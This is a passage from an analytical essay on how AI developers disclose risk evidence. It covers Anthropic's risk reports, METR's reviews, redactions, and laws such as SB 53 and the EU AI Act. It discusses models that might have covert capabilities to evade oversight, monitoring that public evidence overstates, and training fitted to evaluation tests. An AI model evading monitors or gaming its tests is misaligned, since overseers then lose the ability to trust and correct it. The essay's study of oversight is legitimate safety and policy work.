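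probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic mostly estimates these factors in words. For example, it calls unknown severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and gives four supporting reasons with weaker grades:

| Evidence | How likely it makes the misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
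| Experience with training designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training these models actually received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If the base rate of misalignment is 10% and each reason divides the odds by 4, together they divide the odds by 256 and lower the probability to about 0.04%. But these reasons all rely on a separate claim, that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" (roughly, abilities to get around the company's oversight on purpose). According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

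Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the models do have such capabilities, and that in this case all four kinds of evidence would look reassuring anyway. The probability of misalignment is then about 1.1%, some 26 times higher than before. In the earlier example where a dangerous release cost 1,000, the panel should have released a system only if this probability was below about 0.5%. The first probability is below that threshold and the second is above it, so a panel that received only the four grades could not tell whether to release the system. It would also need to know how far the grades depend on one another.

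People can also interpret words differently, as they did with the verbal labels for forensic matches. One panel member may take "somewhat unlikely" to mean 40% and another 20%.

Mowshowitz objects to another grade, the claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, the company's monitoring has already missed it, so there is less reason to expect the safeguards to catch its effects. But he accepts that the overall risk is low. Anthropic's claims implied "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain.

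A company's interests don't always determine what it publishes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the misalignment rating in February had been "very low". The August report also disclosed an embarrassing gap in the company's protection against biological weapons, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz was sceptical when he came to the reports, but now thinks they reveal a lot that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. His view depends on the company not silently leaving out the worst of it, which readers of the public version can't check.

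### Who checks the company's judgement

Reviewers who see the unredacted text are best placed to check whether redactions are appropriate, so they protect readers much better than reviewers who see only the public version. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it redacted some passages because they would have increased the risk of misuse, and others because they would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. The company showed all the redacted text to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

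The August report includes an unusual addition, a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude. The review includes the concern that training may have fitted the models to the tests used to judge them. Because the report is about whether such models are trustworthy, a model's review of it offers little reassurance, though it can still identify a mistake. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

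METR has reviewed parts of both reports. In February Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development as very low. Its judgement of the model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes. METR (2026) criticized the survey's sample size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

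A panel that read only "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would have missed most of this. METR did agree, but its agreement would have given the panel no reason to trust the company's survey the next time.

#### The October review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and reached a similar verdict. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Limited capability becomes a weaker reason with each more capable model, while good safeguards might have carried over. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

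A reviewer who had read the internal version thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of some examples that the public never saw. Readers of the public version therefore had reason to trust the monitoring too much. This doesn't prove that Anthropic cut the examples to make its monitoring look better, since details of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But the omission favoured the company, and outsiders learned of it only because the reviewer had seen both versions.

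Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company's comments. The publication of such a critical review is some evidence that Anthropic didn't use its veto to suppress criticism. But the notice that discloses the veto is part of the review, so blocking the review would also have hidden the notice, and readers can't tell how many reviews a company has blocked.

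The terms have since changed. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the company has no veto over their published risk analysis.

#### The November review

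METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the August report's section on automated research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

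The threshold concerns whether AI has roughly doubled the company's rate of progress. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

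Here the public learned the verdict but not how uncertain it was. A speed-up of 1.97 would be practically the same as one of 2.03, but they fall on different sides of the threshold. A reader who knew only that the company was below it couldn't tell whether the margin was narrow or comfortable. Anthropic produced this effect by rounding the result, without having to withhold it.

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is a case where an evaluator could publish its conclusions but not its reasons. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove "confidential information that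 could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

His reason is serious, because if AI research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing the methods that speed it up would make things worse. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead over competitors would give the same reason. METR didn't endorse the reason, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redacted evidence was ambiguous, so other experts might have read it differently.

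The agreement limited the damage by letting METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew that something was missing and roughly where. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had earlier argued for publishing the evidence behind such judgements, went further than the review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her view that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

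These redactions kept nothing from Anthropic's own decision makers, so they aren't withholding in the strict sense. But legislators deciding on a new law and officials deciding whether to restrict a model are decision makers too, and unless they have other access, they see only what the company makes public.

### Findings without a visible response

A company may not act on the evidence it is shown. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer, of a kind the developers' own safety frameworks treat as a possible hazard.

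The researchers classed 179 of the 211 findings as significant risks and looked for a public response to each. A response counted only if the company documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one case led to binding action.

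These figures don't show that companies ignored 86% of the warnings. A company may fix a problem without announcing it or without crediting the people who found it. Some findings may have concerned models that the company was already replacing. The public record also doesn't show how a release panel weighed a finding, or whether the panel read it, so this count can't distinguish a company that misread the evidence from one that understood it but preferred to launch.

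Still, the result makes it harder to argue that companies should withhold signals because decision makers overreact to them. If companies' visible responses reflect how they actually react, too little reaction is at least as great a worry, and underweighting alone is no reason to hide a signal. A company with no visible response to most serious outside warnings also has a weak claim to decide which internal warnings to pass on.

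The Belfer Center compared evaluation organizations with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A company would then have to answer a finding, even if only to dispute it. This would be useful for probe scores because a written answer would show whether the company distrusts the error rates or the panel.

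### What the law makes companies show

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies ways to verify the companies' claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe this as an answer to the dilemma that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early but may act too late if they wait. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

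As enacted in 2025, the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it regular summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. They may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If they do, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years.

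That redaction clause covers published documents and doesn't generally permit companies to keep results from the state. But a summary leaves the company a lot of discretion. A developer that considered its deception probe unreliable could probably leave a flag out of the summary, unless the omission made its statements about catastrophic risk materially misleading, which the law forbids. The state would then have no reason to ask about the flag.

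European regulators have stronger powers. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'* that since August 2, 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The AI Act also allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers to information requests. So if the Office asked for a probe score, a company couldn't lawfully withhold it for fear that officials would misread it. But the Office would have to know that the probe existed or make a request broad enough to include it.

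Martino Lena is more worried about choices that nobody questions because they look technical. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous requests. When the model refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. Another developer could count refusals as failures and report a score that makes its model look much safer, and both scores would be accurate under their own rules. She proposes that regulators keep a public list of the points where developers have to make such choices, so that each developer must state what it decided and why.

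A company can also withhold the model itself. Anthropic didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, and a few days later Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that both decisions may have been made in good faith, but she objects that safety depended on what the company happened to decide.

Officials who cannot compel an answer have to rely on letters. After Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs had found three security incidents, Rep. Casar of Texas asked for details. A follow-up letter from his office listed questions the company had not fully answered, including which models and what period the review covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were no other incidents. Without the first answer, outsiders cannot calculate an incident rate for any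 particular model. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for what it knows about accelerating AI research, including the unredacted METR report.

### Making withholding accountable

A company that wanted to withhold some scores from its release panel could borrow from several of these arrangements, each of which would make it harder to hide a score for the wrong reason.

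An independent gatekeeper would decide whether a score reaches the panel. This person should gain nothing from a launch and should not report to anyone who does. The six METR staff with near-employee access show that an outsider can work inside a company and see the raw evidence. But even an independent gatekeeper can't pass on a flag that the company doesn't disclose, and according to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests for information during METR's November assessment. A company would therefore have to run the probe on every model on a fixed schedule and send the result to the gatekeeper automatically.

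The gatekeeper also needs oversight. The panel may notice and complain if the gatekeeper shows a score that should have been withheld, but it has no score to examine when the gatekeeper wrongly withholds one. A regulator or a second evaluator should therefore check a random sample of the withheld scores.

**A sealed record** would preserve the evidence for those checks. For each model, it would contain the score, the error rates that staff believed at the time, the model version, the reason for withholding and the panel's decision. The company could give a copy to an outside party or publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the record that is practically certain to change if the record is altered. Anyone who later receives the record could recompute the hash to confirm that the record is unchanged.

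The record should include random text, because otherwise an outsider could work out the score by computing the hash of every likely version. A hash also can't show that the record is complete. Staff might run the probe ten times and seal only the best result, so they would have to register each test before running it. SB 53's requirement to keep redacted text for five years creates a weaker record, since the company holds it and nobody outside can tell whether it has changed.

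**Later disclosure** gives the gatekeeper and the company a reason to expect scrutiny. Suppose the company in the earlier example saves 1.15 by hiding a flag, and inspectors open one in ten sealed records. The expected penalty exceeds the saving only if the fine for improper withholding is above 11.5, more than twice the cost of delaying a safe system. If inspectors open half the records, any fine above 2.3 is enough. More frequent inspection can replace very large fines, which courts may be reluctant to impose.

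The timing of disclosure should depend on what the company can still undo. A panel that approves a limited release could see the score a week later and reverse its decision. If the company is about to publish the model's weights, disclosing the score afterwards may help to punish someone, but it can't undo the release. In that case, someone with the power to stop the release should see the score beforehand, even if the panel doesn't. A regulator should get the score at the same time as that person, because the risk of misleading the panel doesn't justify hiding the score from the body that supervises the company.

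A rule fixed before the result is known prevents the gatekeeper from choosing case by case. The rule would specify which kinds of score the panel won't see, for which kinds of model and until when, and it would apply equally to flags and clear results. The company could publish the rule without revealing any scores. The company would also have to give its evidence for the rule, such as a trial in which its own panel made worse decisions with the score than without it.

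The weak point is that the company can change the rule. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The changes may have been improvements, but Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading developer would modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He doesn't want rules that can never be loosened, because companies would then avoid strict ones from the start. A company could allow changes but apply them only to models that it hasn't begun to test. Nobody could then change the rule to hide a flag on a model already being tested, but even a justified change would have to wait for the next model.
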